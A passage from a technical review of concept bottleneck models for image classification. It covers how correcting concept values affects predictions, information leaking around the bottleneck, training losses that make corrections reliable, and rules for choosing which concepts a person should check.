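For example, let the present vector for "red breast" be (2, 1), the absent vector (−1, 0), and p = 0.3. The predictor then receives (−0.1, 0.3). A person who corrects the concept sets p to 1, and the predictor receives (2, 1).

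Vectors can hold details that a single number can't, so embedding models are often more accurate than ordinary bottleneck models. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) compared the designs on predicting hair type and sex from celebrity photographs. The embedding model scored 64.5%, and the better of two ordinary bottleneck models scored 51.0%.

The drawback is that the encoder computes both vectors from the image. Setting p to 1 selects the vector for "concept present", but that vector may be wrong if the image is unclear. De Santis and colleagues tested this by mixing increasing amounts of random noise into the inputs and then correcting misclassified concepts. As they corrected more concepts, the ordinary bottleneck models regained accuracy, but the embedding model's accuracy barely changed.

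De Santis and colleagues' own design learns one standard "present" vector and one standard "absent" vector for each concept, and training pulls the image-based vectors towards them. A correction replaces the whole embedding with the standard vector, which contains nothing from the current image. This model also scored 64.5% on the celebrity photographs, and on noisy inputs it responded to corrections about as well as an ordinary bottleneck model. They tested only random noise, not other ways that inputs can differ from the training data. On clean inputs, corrections changed little for most designs and datasets, mainly because the concept estimates were already accurate.

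### Edits that persist through a video forecast

In a forecasting system, an edit can affect later predictions as well as the current one. *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives five short stretches of video, for example of someone making coffee, and forecasts the activity in the next three. It describes each stretch with 128 named concepts. It predicts the next set of concept values from the current ones, derives the activity from the predicted values, and repeats the process, so an edit to the current values carries through to every later step. In one example, lowering "coffee grinder" to 0.1 changed the forecast two and three steps ahead from "add coffee" to no labelled activity.

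Knab and colleagues tested five concept edits per case on three datasets, using 30 wrong and 30 correct forecasts per dataset in each of three training runs. The edits fixed 26% to 34% of the wrong forecasts and made none of the correct ones wrong.

These edits used information that nobody has when making a forecast. The new concept values came from the next stretch of video, and the program used the true future activity to decide which concepts to edit. Edits chosen to favour the true activity are unlikely to spoil a correct forecast, so the absence of damage is weak evidence that ordinary edits would be safe.

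Knab and colleagues also had a vision-language model choose the edits without information about the future. Its edits fixed 10% to 13% of the wrong forecasts, but on average they lowered the probability of the true activity by 3 to 13 percentage points. When they gave the model the true activity and the effect of each possible edit, and had it choose edits one at a time, its edits fixed 58% to 76%. They describe choosing edits without future information as an open problem.

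### Boosting concepts instead of overwriting them

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier built on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared numerical space. The classifier scores an image and every class name on the same long list of named concepts, then picks the class whose scores best match the image's. Only the five concepts that contribute most to each match are counted.

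Shi and colleagues obtained concept labels from an automatic object detector and tried several ways of using them. The most successful method added a moderate amount to the score of every concept labelled as present and left the other scores unchanged. They tested it on bird images and on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Edit | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on birds |
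|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Boost the concepts labelled as present | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| The same boost with concept names shuffled | 81.08% | 53.54% |
| Overwrite all scores with labels of 0 or 1 | 49.41% | 58.64% |

The boost fixed 41% of the wrong answers on ImageNet and made 2.67% of the right ones wrong. On the bird dataset, it fixed 61% and made 9.92% wrong. Larger boosts made more right answers wrong and gave smaller gains or none.

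Overwriting the model's scores with zeros and ones, the standard procedure, lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about 32 percentage points. Shi and colleagues explain that these values discard the strength of each score and are unlike anything the model saw in training. The detector also misses some concepts, and overwriting treats them as absent.

In the shuffled version, each image got as many boosts as before, but they went to the wrong concepts. The gain disappeared, so it depends on boosting the right concepts, not just on raising scores.

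However, the labels contained information about each image's true class. The detector searched the image only for concepts on a list that a language model had written for that class. Boosting the concepts it found would therefore tend to favour the true class even if the detector had picked them at random from the list.

In another test, Shi and colleagues deleted every concept not on the true class's list and corrected nothing else. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, nearly as much as with the boost, which indicates how much the list alone contributes. A version of the model that had not learned to treat unlisted concepts as absent became slightly less accurate in the same test. The shuffled control can't separate the two explanations, because shuffling breaks the link to the class list as well as the link to the image. Boosting random concepts from the true class's list would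 be a better control.

### Labels that give away the answer

*Caption Bottleneck Models*, by Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), has a more obvious version of the same flaw. In their system, one model writes several captions for an image, a program removes any class names, and a text classifier identifies the image from the captions alone. In their test of "human intervention", a program rather than a person adds the top-ranked phrase for the image's true class to every caption.

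Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on three datasets, for example from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds. These figures cover only images from the 20 classes the classifier most often got wrong. Cagliyan and colleagues had ranked the phrases by how much the classifier's score for a class drops when the phrase is missing. The program was therefore adding a phrase already known to push the classifier towards the right answer, whether or not the photograph showed what the phrase described.

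*Chat-CBM* (2025) uses a similar procedure for datasets without concept labels. A language model is given the true class and selects which concepts to emphasise, remove or add. Experiments like these show that a classifier responds to changes in its text, but not that a person who doesn't know the answer could find a useful change.

The standard bird labels have a subtler version of the problem, and it affects many more experiments. These labels come from a majority vote within each species, so if a species has red males and brown females, every bird in it might be labeled red. A person looking at a photograph of a female would correctly report brown, but the simulated expert would enter red because its label describes the species rather than the individual bird.

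Each species has its own profile, so a full set of labels identifies the species. High accuracy after correcting every label shows only that the predictor has learned which profile belongs to each of the 200 species. Even a partial set can reveal a lot, since eight yes-or-no values have 256 possible combinations, in principle enough to tell 200 species apart, and correcting a group supplies several values at once.

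Methods that spread a correction to other concepts may benefit most from labels that are the same for every bird of a species. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that their covariance matrix can learn this class-wise structure. After a few corrections, such a method could in effect infer the species and fill in its remaining concepts, which it couldn't do as reliably if the labels described individual birds. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tested their method on synthetic data in which each example has its own concept values, so the bird data isn't their only evidence.

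Koh and colleagues reduced the problem by correcting only attributes of body parts visible in the photograph, but they still called their bird results optimistic. Their knee result is sounder in this respect, because two patients with the same grade can have different findings. But radiologists use those findings to decide the grade, so it is unsurprising that correcting them helped.

### Experts who are free, instant and never wrong

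The horizontal axis of the standard plot counts corrected concepts, but in practice a person's time matters more. At 13 corrections per photograph, the 5,794 test images in the bird set would require about 75,000 separate judgements. A program makes these in moments. A person would also have to find the mistakes, and most of what they checked would already be right, because Koh and colleagues' bird models got only about 3% of the 112 attributes in each photograph wrong.

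The simulated expert doesn't make mistakes or hesitate over a blurred image. People could still do better than these simulations, because a program that picks concepts at random wastes corrections, whereas a birdwatcher might spot the one important error at a glance. How to choose which concepts to correct is a separate research problem.

The design is best suited to testing the model. It shows whether a corrected value affects the answer and which of two models makes better use of the same corrections. If perfect labels don't improve a model's answers, a hurried radiologist's corrections probably won't either. Shi and colleagues also usefully report the share of answers that corrections spoil, which the usual average doesn't show.

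Most of the knee labels were a single radiologist's readings rather than a consensus, so they were closer to a real expert's judgement than the bird labels. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but added that only more careful studies with people could establish this.

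## Tests for predictors that ignore or work around an edit

Most models in the simulated experiments became more accurate when a program supplied true concept values, but Koh and colleagues reported one that did not. They trained its encoder and predictor jointly on knee X-rays, with λ, the weight on concept errors, set to 0.01 instead of 1. This model's concept values matched the radiologists' findings less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error in the severity grade. Correction also did not improve their joint bird model, trained with the same λ of 0.01, when its predictor received logits.

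Before any corrections, that bird model was the most accurate of their three bottleneck models, so ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem. Researchers have since built tests to detect models whose answers stay the same after a correction, get worse, or improve only after many corrections.

### Entering wrong values on purpose

If a predictor relies on the concepts, giving them wrong values should make its answers worse. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) tested this in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, using birds, celebrity faces and AwA2, a set of animal photographs. They replaced more and more concepts with their true values, then with false ones. Researchers run a similar test on language models by altering the models' written reasoning.

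Huang and colleagues compared an ordinary bottleneck model, a concept embedding model and their own variant of the bottleneck model, which trains the encoder's internal filters to form distinct groups. On birds, the embedding model gained less from true values than the other two, and it lost less from false values than their variant. They interpret a weak response to both as a sign that information is bypassing the editable values, but they caution that the test measures responsiveness, not leakage itself. Each curve comes from a single training run.

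A large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that entering true values would help. In the earlier toy model, whose side channel recorded the encoder's mistakes, entering the wrong value in every case would cut accuracy from 100% to 10%. The model would therefore pass this test, even though correct edits also lower its accuracy.

A small drop can also have a harmless explanation, since a predictor may weigh several related concepts together and discount one that conflicts with the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues note in *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) that concept embedding models tolerate some wrong entries, and suggest that the models' vectors may let the predictor compensate for a person's mistakes.

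### Predicting the answer from irrelevant concepts

A concept that has nothing to do with the answer should not help to predict it. If the encoder's estimate of that concept does help, the estimate must carry other information. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, turned this idea into a score called LEAK:

1. Rank the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first.
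2. Train a linear classifier to predict the answer from the true values of the first ℓ concepts.
3. Train another on the encoder's estimates of the same concepts, and subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms.)
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, and average the gaps, counting negative ones as zero.

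Dividing the average by Z, which is 1 minus the mean F1 score with true values, gives the score a maximum of 1:

LEAK = (1 / (k × Z)) × Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0).

Suppose a model has three concepts. As concepts are added, the classifier that uses true values scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the one that uses estimates scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which average about 0.17. Dividing that average by Z, which is 0.4, gives a LEAK of about 0.42.

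Debole and colleagues applied the score to models that learn concepts from labels produced by a vision-language model instead of by people. Across three datasets, they found that accurate concepts did not reliably score well on this and related measures.

LEAK measures what information the estimates contain, but not whether the model's own predictor uses it. It also does not cover side channels, and a linear classifier can miss information that appears only when values are combined. The toy model with the error-recording side channel would show no positive gap, because its one true concept predicts the answer better than the estimate does. A high score does not mean that corrections will fail. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that leakage has made some models respond better to correction.

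### Comparing estimated concepts with true ones

A more direct test compares a model's accuracy when it uses its own concept estimates with its accuracy when it is given the true value of every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga did this with bird models that had only 22 named concepts. Correcting the concepts did not raise accuracy in a joint model that used logits, a model with a 500-value side channel, or an embedding model trained without corrections.

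This comparison can miss harm that occurs partway. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested models on sets of twelve handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether the digits add up to at least half of the highest possible total, and the concepts were the digits themselves. The concept list was therefore complete, and an independently trained bottleneck model had no side channel. Its results, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, were as follows:

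| Share of concepts corrected | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 87.7 |
| 25% | 84.1 |
| 50% | 85.7 |
| 75% | 87.0 |
| 100% | 88.4 |

A person who corrected a quarter of the concepts would, on average, have made the answers worse, although the first and last rows alone show a slight improvement.

### Penalties for harm at the end and along the way

Verghese and colleagues studied such partial corrections systematically. They tested two additions to the usual training objective. Let ℓ(S) be the loss on one case after a program has corrected the concepts in S, with the side channel unchanged. The endpoint loss, which Espinosa Zarlenga had already proposed, is the average loss after correcting every named concept:

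L_int = average of ℓ(all concepts).

To constrain partly corrected states as well, Verghese and colleagues added a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)).

The average is over cases and over possible steps, where a step corrects one more concept i when those in S already have their true values. The full objective is

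L = L_task + λ_c L_concept + λ_int L_int + λ_mono L_mono,

where L_task and L_concept are the usual errors on the answer and on the concepts, and each λ is a weight.

The monotonic loss is stricter than the monotonicity defined earlier, which concerned only the average loss. Suppose a correction lowers the loss on one case from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises it on another from 0.2 to 0.3. The average loss falls, but L_mono is still 0.05, because the decrease on the first case does not cancel the increase on the second.

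There are too many possible steps to check them all during training, so Verghese and colleagues sampled five for each batch of examples. They also let L_mono change only the predictor and the side channel, because training could otherwise have reduced the penalty by making the encoder's concept estimates less accurate.

In Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiments, putting a heavy weight on the endpoint loss was enough alone to make the three kinds of bird model that had not responded to correction start responding. Before correction, the one with the 500-value side channel identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same 22 concepts and no side channel.

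A model can also learn to respond to edits without learning to give its user accurate concept estimates. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no penalty for concept errors, but overwrote 22 of its internal values with true concepts while computing the endpoint loss. The network became responsive to corrections, but its own values tracked the concepts less well than a bottleneck model's, scoring about 81 against 94, where 50 is chance. This would make it harder for a person to spot errors by reading those values.

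### Synthetic data: all 32 states and 120 orders

Verghese and colleagues first used artificial data, which let them control how much the named concepts left out. Each example had five named concepts and between two and 15 unnamed ones, and the yes-or-no answer depended on both. The model had a side channel of five values. Five concepts allow 2⁵ = 32 sets of corrections and 5! = 120 orders for making them, so the researchers could check every one. They trained 10,500 models with different settings.

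Without either additional loss, 84% of the correction orders, or paths, were harmful. The endpoint loss removed the average harm from full correction, but some partial corrections were still harmful. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The monotonic loss alone was less effective than the endpoint loss at preventing harm after full correction.

An increase of one standard deviation in the answer's dependence on unnamed concepts was associated with increases of 0.37 standard deviations in the harm of full correction and 0.24 standard deviations in the share of harmful paths. The largest partial harm showed no such association.

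At moderate weights, the two losses changed accuracy before correction by at most 0.043 percentage points.

### Bird photographs: 80 concept sets and 512 orders

Verghese and colleagues ran a more realistic test on the bird photographs. They selected 80 sets of 50 concepts from the dataset's 312 attributes and trained three models on each set, all with a side channel of 32 values. One model had neither additional loss, another had only the endpoint loss, and the third had both. Fifty concepts allow 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of corrections, too many to check, so they tested the same 512 random orders on all three models.

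| Training | Average harm of correcting all 50 | Largest partial harm found | Share of harmful paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| Endpoint and monotonic losses | — | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, correcting them lowered the average loss slightly, but 91.2% of paths still passed through at least one harmful state.

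That share doesn't measure the size of the harm, because a path counted as harmful if any of its 49 intermediate states raised the average loss by more than 0.00000001. The loss here is the cross-entropy, so a rise can be converted into a fall in the probability given to the right species. A rise of 0.0054, the average across models for the worst state found, is equivalent to that probability falling from 60% to about 59.7%. Even the 0.0198 rise from full correction without either loss is equivalent to a fall from 60% to 58.8%. These are averages over 2,374 test photographs, so there could still be large errors on a few of them.

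This experiment used attribute labels for individual photographs rather than a majority vote for each species, so the labels revealed less about the correct species than in most bird experiments. Individual labels are also noisier, which is why Koh and colleagues had used majority votes. Some "corrections" may have replaced a right estimate with an annotator's mistake, which could account for part of the measured harm.

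Verghese and colleagues measured incompleteness by training a linear classifier on the true values of each set of 50 concepts, then dividing its loss by that of a classifier that used only how common each species was. A score of 0 would mean that the concepts fully determine the species, and 1 that they are useless for predicting it. The 80 sets scored between 0.60 and 0.86. Sets with higher scores tended to have more of every kind of harm, but the associations were modest. An increase of one standard deviation in incompleteness was associated with increases of 0.19 standard deviations in the share of harmful paths, 0.13 in the harm of full correction and 0.08 in the largest partial harm.

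Their explanation is that a model with an incomplete list has to rely on its side channel and may learn to interpret it together with the encoder's uncorrected estimates, as in the extreme case of Theorem 1. All 80 sets were far from complete, so the bird results don't show how much harm remains when a list is nearly complete.

The extra losses did not lower accuracy before correction, which was 77.9% with neither loss, 78.2% with the endpoint loss and 78.1% with both. But they raised the mean squared error of the concept estimates from 0.141 to 0.156 with the endpoint loss and to 0.146 with both. The tests also corrected concepts in random orders, whereas a person would probably start with the concepts that look wrong or matter most.

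### Rehearsing corrections during training

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues had already tried another approach in 2023, which was to let the model practise receiving help. Developers of concept embedding models often replace a random quarter of the estimates with true values during training. But this penalises a wrong answer equally whether the model has received one correction or twenty, so it gives the model no particular reason to do better with more help. Their model, the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), practises on sequences of corrections:

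1. Correct each concept with a probability of 0.25 and compute the answer.
2. Choose at random how many further corrections, T, to make, up to a limit of between two and six.
3. Let a selection policy, which the model learns at the same time, choose those concepts one by one.
4. Compute the answer again, and penalise errors in both answers.

The penalty is

L_pred = (loss at the start + γ^T × loss at the end) / (1 + γ^T),

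and γ is usually 1.1. After one correction, the final answer has 52% of the weight, and after six it has 64%. Further terms reward accurate concept estimates and train the selection policy.

On birds, IntCEM in its best setting scored 78.0% before correction, and an ordinary embedding model scored 79.0%. When a program corrected a random quarter of the concept groups, IntCEM reached 88.5% and the ordinary model 84.1%. With every group corrected, IntCEM reached 99.9% and the ordinary model 96.8%, although a full set of these labels is enough to identify the species.

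The advantage took more corrections to appear when the models started with only a quarter of the concept groups. Correcting a quarter of those groups left the two almost level, at 78.3% and 77.8%. The gap grew to 3.5 percentage points after correcting half of them and to five points after correcting them all.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied the same training to ordinary bottleneck models. Models that passed probabilities to the predictor did not improve, and those that passed logits improved only after many corrections and varied widely between training runs. One likely reason is that replacing a single number with a constant cuts off the training signal to the encoder, whereas a corrected embedding still depends on the image, so the signal can reach the encoder.

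Training a model to rely on corrections can make it more vulnerable to wrong ones. When the researchers deliberately entered wrong values, IntCEM's accuracy dropped sharply after only a few. It dropped even further when IntCEM's own policy chose the concepts, presumably because it chooses influential ones. This strong response would be a good sign under Huang and colleagues' test, but it is a weakness if the person entering the values is tired or mistaken. IntCEM also showed more leakage than the ordinary embedding model on four of five tasks, and its developers suspect that it uses the leaked information to benefit more from corrections.

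### When the leaked information goes bad

Leaked information can be useful on familiar images but harmful on unfamiliar ones. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added scattered black and white pixels to test photographs and then corrected the concepts. Once every concept was correct, the ordinary bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but the embedding model was still much less accurate on the noisy images.

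They call this leakage poisoning. In an ordinary bottleneck model, each correction replaces an estimate with a constant, so once every concept has been corrected, no information from the noisy image remains. An embedding model still computes its corrected vectors from the noisy image, a weakness that De Santis and colleagues also found.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such cases. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that uses only those corrected values and not the image.

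Their remedy, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), gives each concept standard "present" and "absent" vectors, as De Santis and colleagues' design does. It then adds an adjustment computed from the current image, and shrinks that adjustment when the encoder is unsure:

vector = standard vector + (1 − H(p)) × adjustment.

Here, p is the encoder's estimated probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. At p = 0.99 the model keeps 92% of the adjustment, at 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. This scaling relies on the encoder's tendency to be less certain about noisy images. If the encoder were confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, the model would still keep most of the distorted adjustment.

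Training also penalizes wrong answers when the model uses only the standard vectors and the true concepts. This penalty resembles the endpoint loss but uses no image-based information. Training randomly drops some adjustments as well, so that the predictor learns to work without them.

On unaltered images, MixCEM responded to corrections about as well as IntCEM or better. On noisy images, it was more accurate after correction than the other models that let information bypass the concepts. The largest gains, up to about 48% over the ordinary embedding model and 41% over IntCEM, came on the animal photographs when the models had only a tenth of the concepts. MixCEM usually stayed near or above the minimum standard, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated with a separate network. The clearest exception was CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images whose concept labels came from an automatic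 system and contain many errors.

They also tested blurring, lower resolution and other changes, including misleading backgrounds. The background test used a dataset from Koh and colleagues in which each bird species appears against one type of background in training and a different type in testing. When the list of concepts was incomplete and every concept on it was corrected, MixCEM was more than ten percentage points more accurate than IntCEM on the new backgrounds.

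MixCEM does not solve the problem completely. If an image is so distorted that even a person can't recognise a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and the distorted information may remain. With an incomplete list of concepts, even full correction doesn't always restore accuracy to its level on clean images. Before any correction, with 5% of pixels corrupted and only a quarter of the bird concepts, MixCEM identified 29.7% of birds and the ordinary embedding model 24.1%, compared with about 74% for both on clean images.

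### Penalising the leakage itself

Developers can also penalise leakage directly. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this in a classifier that assigns news articles to categories using a photograph and a short text. In an ordinary jointly trained version, they found that poorly estimated concepts leaked more information about the answer. Concepts that leaked more about the answer also leaked more about each other, so they chose to penalise only leakage about the answer. For each concept, their penalty is

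L_leak = [(I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)]²,

where ĉ is the estimate, c the true value and y the answer. To make this usable in training, they replaced the usual method of sorting values into bins with a smooth estimate of how the values are distributed.

Moreau and colleagues report that their model greatly reduced leakage while matching the accuracy of a network with no bottleneck. Their model differs from an ordinary one in its more flexible predictor as well as in the penalty.

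An imperfect estimate with no leaked information usually carries less information about the answer than the true concept does. Because the difference is squared, the penalty applies to this shortfall too. A model could reduce the penalty by making the estimate more accurate, or by adding leaked information until the two amounts match. The penalty is also computed for one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of values reveals.

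### What each remedy costs

The accuracy figures below are for answers before any correction. They come from different experiments, so each is meaningful only against its own comparison.

| Remedy | Effect on accuracy | Failure that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 47.6% with 22 bird concepts, against 73.3% for a model with a side channel and the endpoint loss | Accuracy improves only after many corrections |
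| Endpoint loss | 0.3 points higher on birds | Some partial corrections make answers slightly worse |
| Endpoint and monotonic losses | 0.2 points higher on birds | The same, but less often and by much less |
| IntCEM | About 1 point lower than an ordinary embedding model on birds | Weak response on noisy images; large errors after wrong entries |
| MixCEM | Between 0.7 points higher and 1.4 points lower than an ordinary embedding model on six tasks | Incomplete recovery on altered images |
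| Leakage penalty | Little or no loss on news articles | Low leakage does not ensure a useful response |

Independent training loses the most accuracy when the concept list is short, and correcting concepts recovers it slowly. In the IntCEM experiments, an independently trained model with a quarter of the bird concept groups scored 44.8% before correction. Correcting a quarter of those groups raised this to only 48.2%, and correcting all of them raised it to 69.5%. Still, corrections to such a model leave no distorted image information behind, which could matter more than accuracy if image quality varies a lot.

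The endpoint loss requires comparatively little extra training. In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's tests, it added only about 10% to an embedding model's training time, and it fixes the worst failure, in which the model doesn't respond to an edit at all. Whether to add the monotonic loss as well depends on how much small average harms matter. On birds, it prevented a drop of about 0.3 percentage points in the probability of a species that started at 60%, which may not justify the extra training. In a medical system where people usually stop after two or three corrections, developers would need to measure the harm at those early steps, and on individual patients, before deciding to leave out the monotonic loss.

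## Comparisons of rules for choosing what to correct

Many of the experiments described so far corrected concepts in random order. A radiologist who has time to check only two of ten findings needs a better way to choose them. A selection policy is a rule for choosing which concepts a person should check, and on which cases. Most policies score each concept and put the highest-scoring ones first.

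### Six ways to score a concept

Shin and colleagues compared six rules in 2023. In the formulas below, ĉᵢ is the encoder's estimate for concept i and cᵢ is the true value. ŷ is the predictor's current set of class probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the sets it would output if a person set concept i to 0 or 1.

- Random choice gives each concept a random score.
- Concept uncertainty is H(ĉᵢ), the entropy of the estimate, which is highest at 0.5.
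- Contribution to the output is the sum over all classes j of |ĉᵢ × ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|. The derivative measures how fast the score of class j changes with the estimate.
- Expected change in the output is (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ₀ ∥ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ₁ ∥ ŷ). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which measures how far the new probabilities p are from the old ones q.
- Expected fall in output entropy is H(ŷ) − [(1 − ĉᵢ) × H(ŷ₀) + ĉᵢ × H(ŷ₁)]. (Shin and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign, but their description matches the version here.)
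- True error is |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires the true values that the person is supposed to supply.

Suppose a predictor computes the logit 0.1a + 3b − 1.5, and the encoder estimates a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. The logit is 0.95, so the probability is 0.72. The estimate of a is maximally uncertain, but finding out whether a is present moves the probability only to 0.71 or 0.73. Finding out whether b is present moves it to 0.19 if b is absent and to 0.82 if b is present. The divergences from the original prediction in these two cases are 0.6102 and 0.0294, so the expected change for b is 0.2 × 0.6102 + 0.8 × 0.0294, or about 0.146 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural).

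| Rule | Score of a | Score of b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept uncertainty | 0.693 | 0.500 | a |
| Contribution (to the logit) | 0.05 | 2.4 | b |
| Expected change | 0.0003 | 0.146 | b |
| Expected fall in entropy | 0.0001 | 0.124 | b |
| True error | 0.5 | 0.8 if b is absent, 0.2 if present | b if absent, otherwise a |

Each rule has a weakness. Concept uncertainty ignores the predictor. Contribution multiplies by the encoder's estimate, so it overlooks concepts that the encoder has missed. If b is present but the encoder outputs 0.01, its contribution is only 0.03, less than that of a. The entropy rule assigns no value to a correction that reverses a confident answer, because probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same entropy.

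*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* proposes a variant that ranks concepts by the potential gain from correcting them, estimated from the size of the error and the predictor's local slope. This avoids the problem with missed concepts, but the variant starts from a case already known to be misclassified.

Confident mistakes by the encoder are a problem for all the usable rules except random choice. If b is absent but the encoder outputs 0.99, the expected change for b drops from 0.146 to about 0.01, because the formula gives a weight of only 1% to the answer that b is absent. A person glancing at the image might notice the mistake immediately.

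### How much a good rule saves

On the bird photographs, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 of the 112 concepts to halve the error when they chose concepts at random, but only 12 when they chose by concept uncertainty. Twenty random corrections lowered the error by less than 4 percentage points, while 20 chosen by uncertainty lowered it by more than 16.

They also used SkinCon, a set of images of skin conditions with concepts labelled by dermatologists. Expected change did best there among the usable rules, but its lead over random choice was smaller than on birds. The error was still around 29% after they had corrected every concept. When they trained the predictor on estimated concepts, it responded badly to true values, so corrections to the skin images raised the average error whichever rule they used.

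The true-error rule did very well on every dataset, which suggests that better rules are possible. Even this rule could be improved, because it ignores how much each concept affects the answer. In the example above, it picks concept a whenever concept b is present, although correcting b from 0.8 to 1 would change the answer about ten times as much as correcting a.

### Whether the ranking of rules holds on other data

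Shin and colleagues generated artificial data to find out why the results differed. One setting controlled how many classes had similar concept values. The entropy rule did worse than random choice when every class had a distinct pattern of values, but better than every rule except true error when classes came in groups of ten with similar patterns. They suggest that reducing uncertainty in the output helps to separate classes within such a group.

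The predictor's training also affected the results. The entropy rule also did worse than random choice in some tests where the predictor had learned from estimated concepts instead of true ones. A developer therefore can't assume that the top rule in a published ranking will be the best for another model, or even that it will beat random choice.

How much any rule could reduce the error also depended on input noise and on how many of the relevant concepts were listed. With moderately noisy inputs, two corrections chosen by uncertainty halved the error, but with very noisy inputs, halving it took 17. When half the relevant concepts were missing from the list, an error of about 13% remained even after every listed concept was correct.

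*Measuring What Matters*, the 2026 set of synthetic benchmarks, uses one selection rule for each of its two tasks, so it can't compare rules or test whether the rankings hold more widely. It does show how much the value of a single rule depends on the model and its concepts.

In one of the tasks, the model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types according to features such as head shape and knees. The selection rule calculates the probability that a person's answers would flip the model's decision, and requests a check only if this probability is above 0.2. (In the example with a and b, checking b has exactly a 0.2 chance of flipping the decision, so the system would not ask.)

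With a good list of concepts and accurate labels, allowing one perfect correction per robot raised a bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%. With a different list, labelled by an automatic system, allowing one correction lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 60.8%. The second model relied on leakage, which any correction erased. Its accuracy dropped by a similar amount when the program entered the model's own estimates, rounded, as corrections. Changing the rule for choosing corrections can't repair a model of this kind, and a rule that picks influential concepts first may lower accuracy sooner.

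### The computer's time and the person's

Let τ_g be the time for one run of the encoder, τ_f the time for one run of the predictor, and τ_i the time a person takes to check one concept. For n checks, random choice and concept uncertainty take a total of

τ_g + τ_f + nτ_i.

Expected change and expected fall in entropy have to try both values of each of the k concepts, so the total becomes

τ_g + (2k + 2)τ_f + nτ_i.

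For the 112 bird attributes, this means 226 runs of the predictor. Contribution needs the equivalent of only three.

Predictors are usually small, so running them many times seldom adds much time. If the predictor takes a hundredth as long as the encoder, 226 runs of it take about as long as two runs of the encoder. Shin and colleagues found that random choice becomes competitive with expected change when a person's time costs very little compared with computing, but they consider this case hypothetical.

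These totals apply if the system scores the concepts once per case and then works down the list. Scoring them again after every answer would take longer, but it would let the system use earlier answers to choose later questions, as Singhi and colleagues' realignment module does.

### Groups of concepts and shared budgets

A person can also correct related concepts together, as in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, where all the wing colours form one group. Shin and colleagues scored each group by averaging the scores of its members. Halving the error then required correcting 11 of the 28 groups with random choice and 7 with uncertainty, a much smaller advantage than the 43 against 12 for individual concepts. The contribution rule no longer beat random choice.

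They suspect that averaging discards useful information. Suppose a group contains ten colours, with one estimated at 0.5 and nine at 0. Its average entropy is 0.07, although the encoder is completely unsure about one colour. A group with a single concept estimated at 0.05 has an entropy of 0.20, so it would be chosen first.

Correcting groups of concepts also worked less well than correcting the same number of individual concepts from different parts of the bird, probably because concepts in a group give the predictor similar information. But if the options in a group are mutually exclusive, a person can correct them all with one answer, so correcting the group may still take less time.

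A budget can also cover many cases instead of one. A hospital with 100 scans and time for 1,000 checks could allow ten checks per scan, or it could use most of them on the scans where the encoder is least certain. Shin and colleagues found that sharing the budget across cases worked better for every informed rule except contribution. Sharing requires all the cases to be available at once, so it suits a daily batch of scans better than a single scan for a patient waiting for a result.

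Any of these rules may select a concept that the person can't see, such as the colour of a hidden wing. A common practice is to enter 0, as if the concept were absent. Shin and colleagues tested this on bird photographs whose concept estimates were all correct already, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level. An interface therefore needs to let the person answer "can't tell" and leave the estimate unchanged.

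### Fewer corrections or less work

Shin and colleagues' figures for birds, 43 and 12, both include checks of values that the model already had right. If their models made about as many mistakes as Koh and colleagues' bird models, three or four per photograph, on average more than two thirds of the 12 well-chosen checks would only have confirmed the model's estimate.

Those checks also take a person time, and some concepts take longer to check than others. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced a policy that accounts for the cost of each query, according to *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024).

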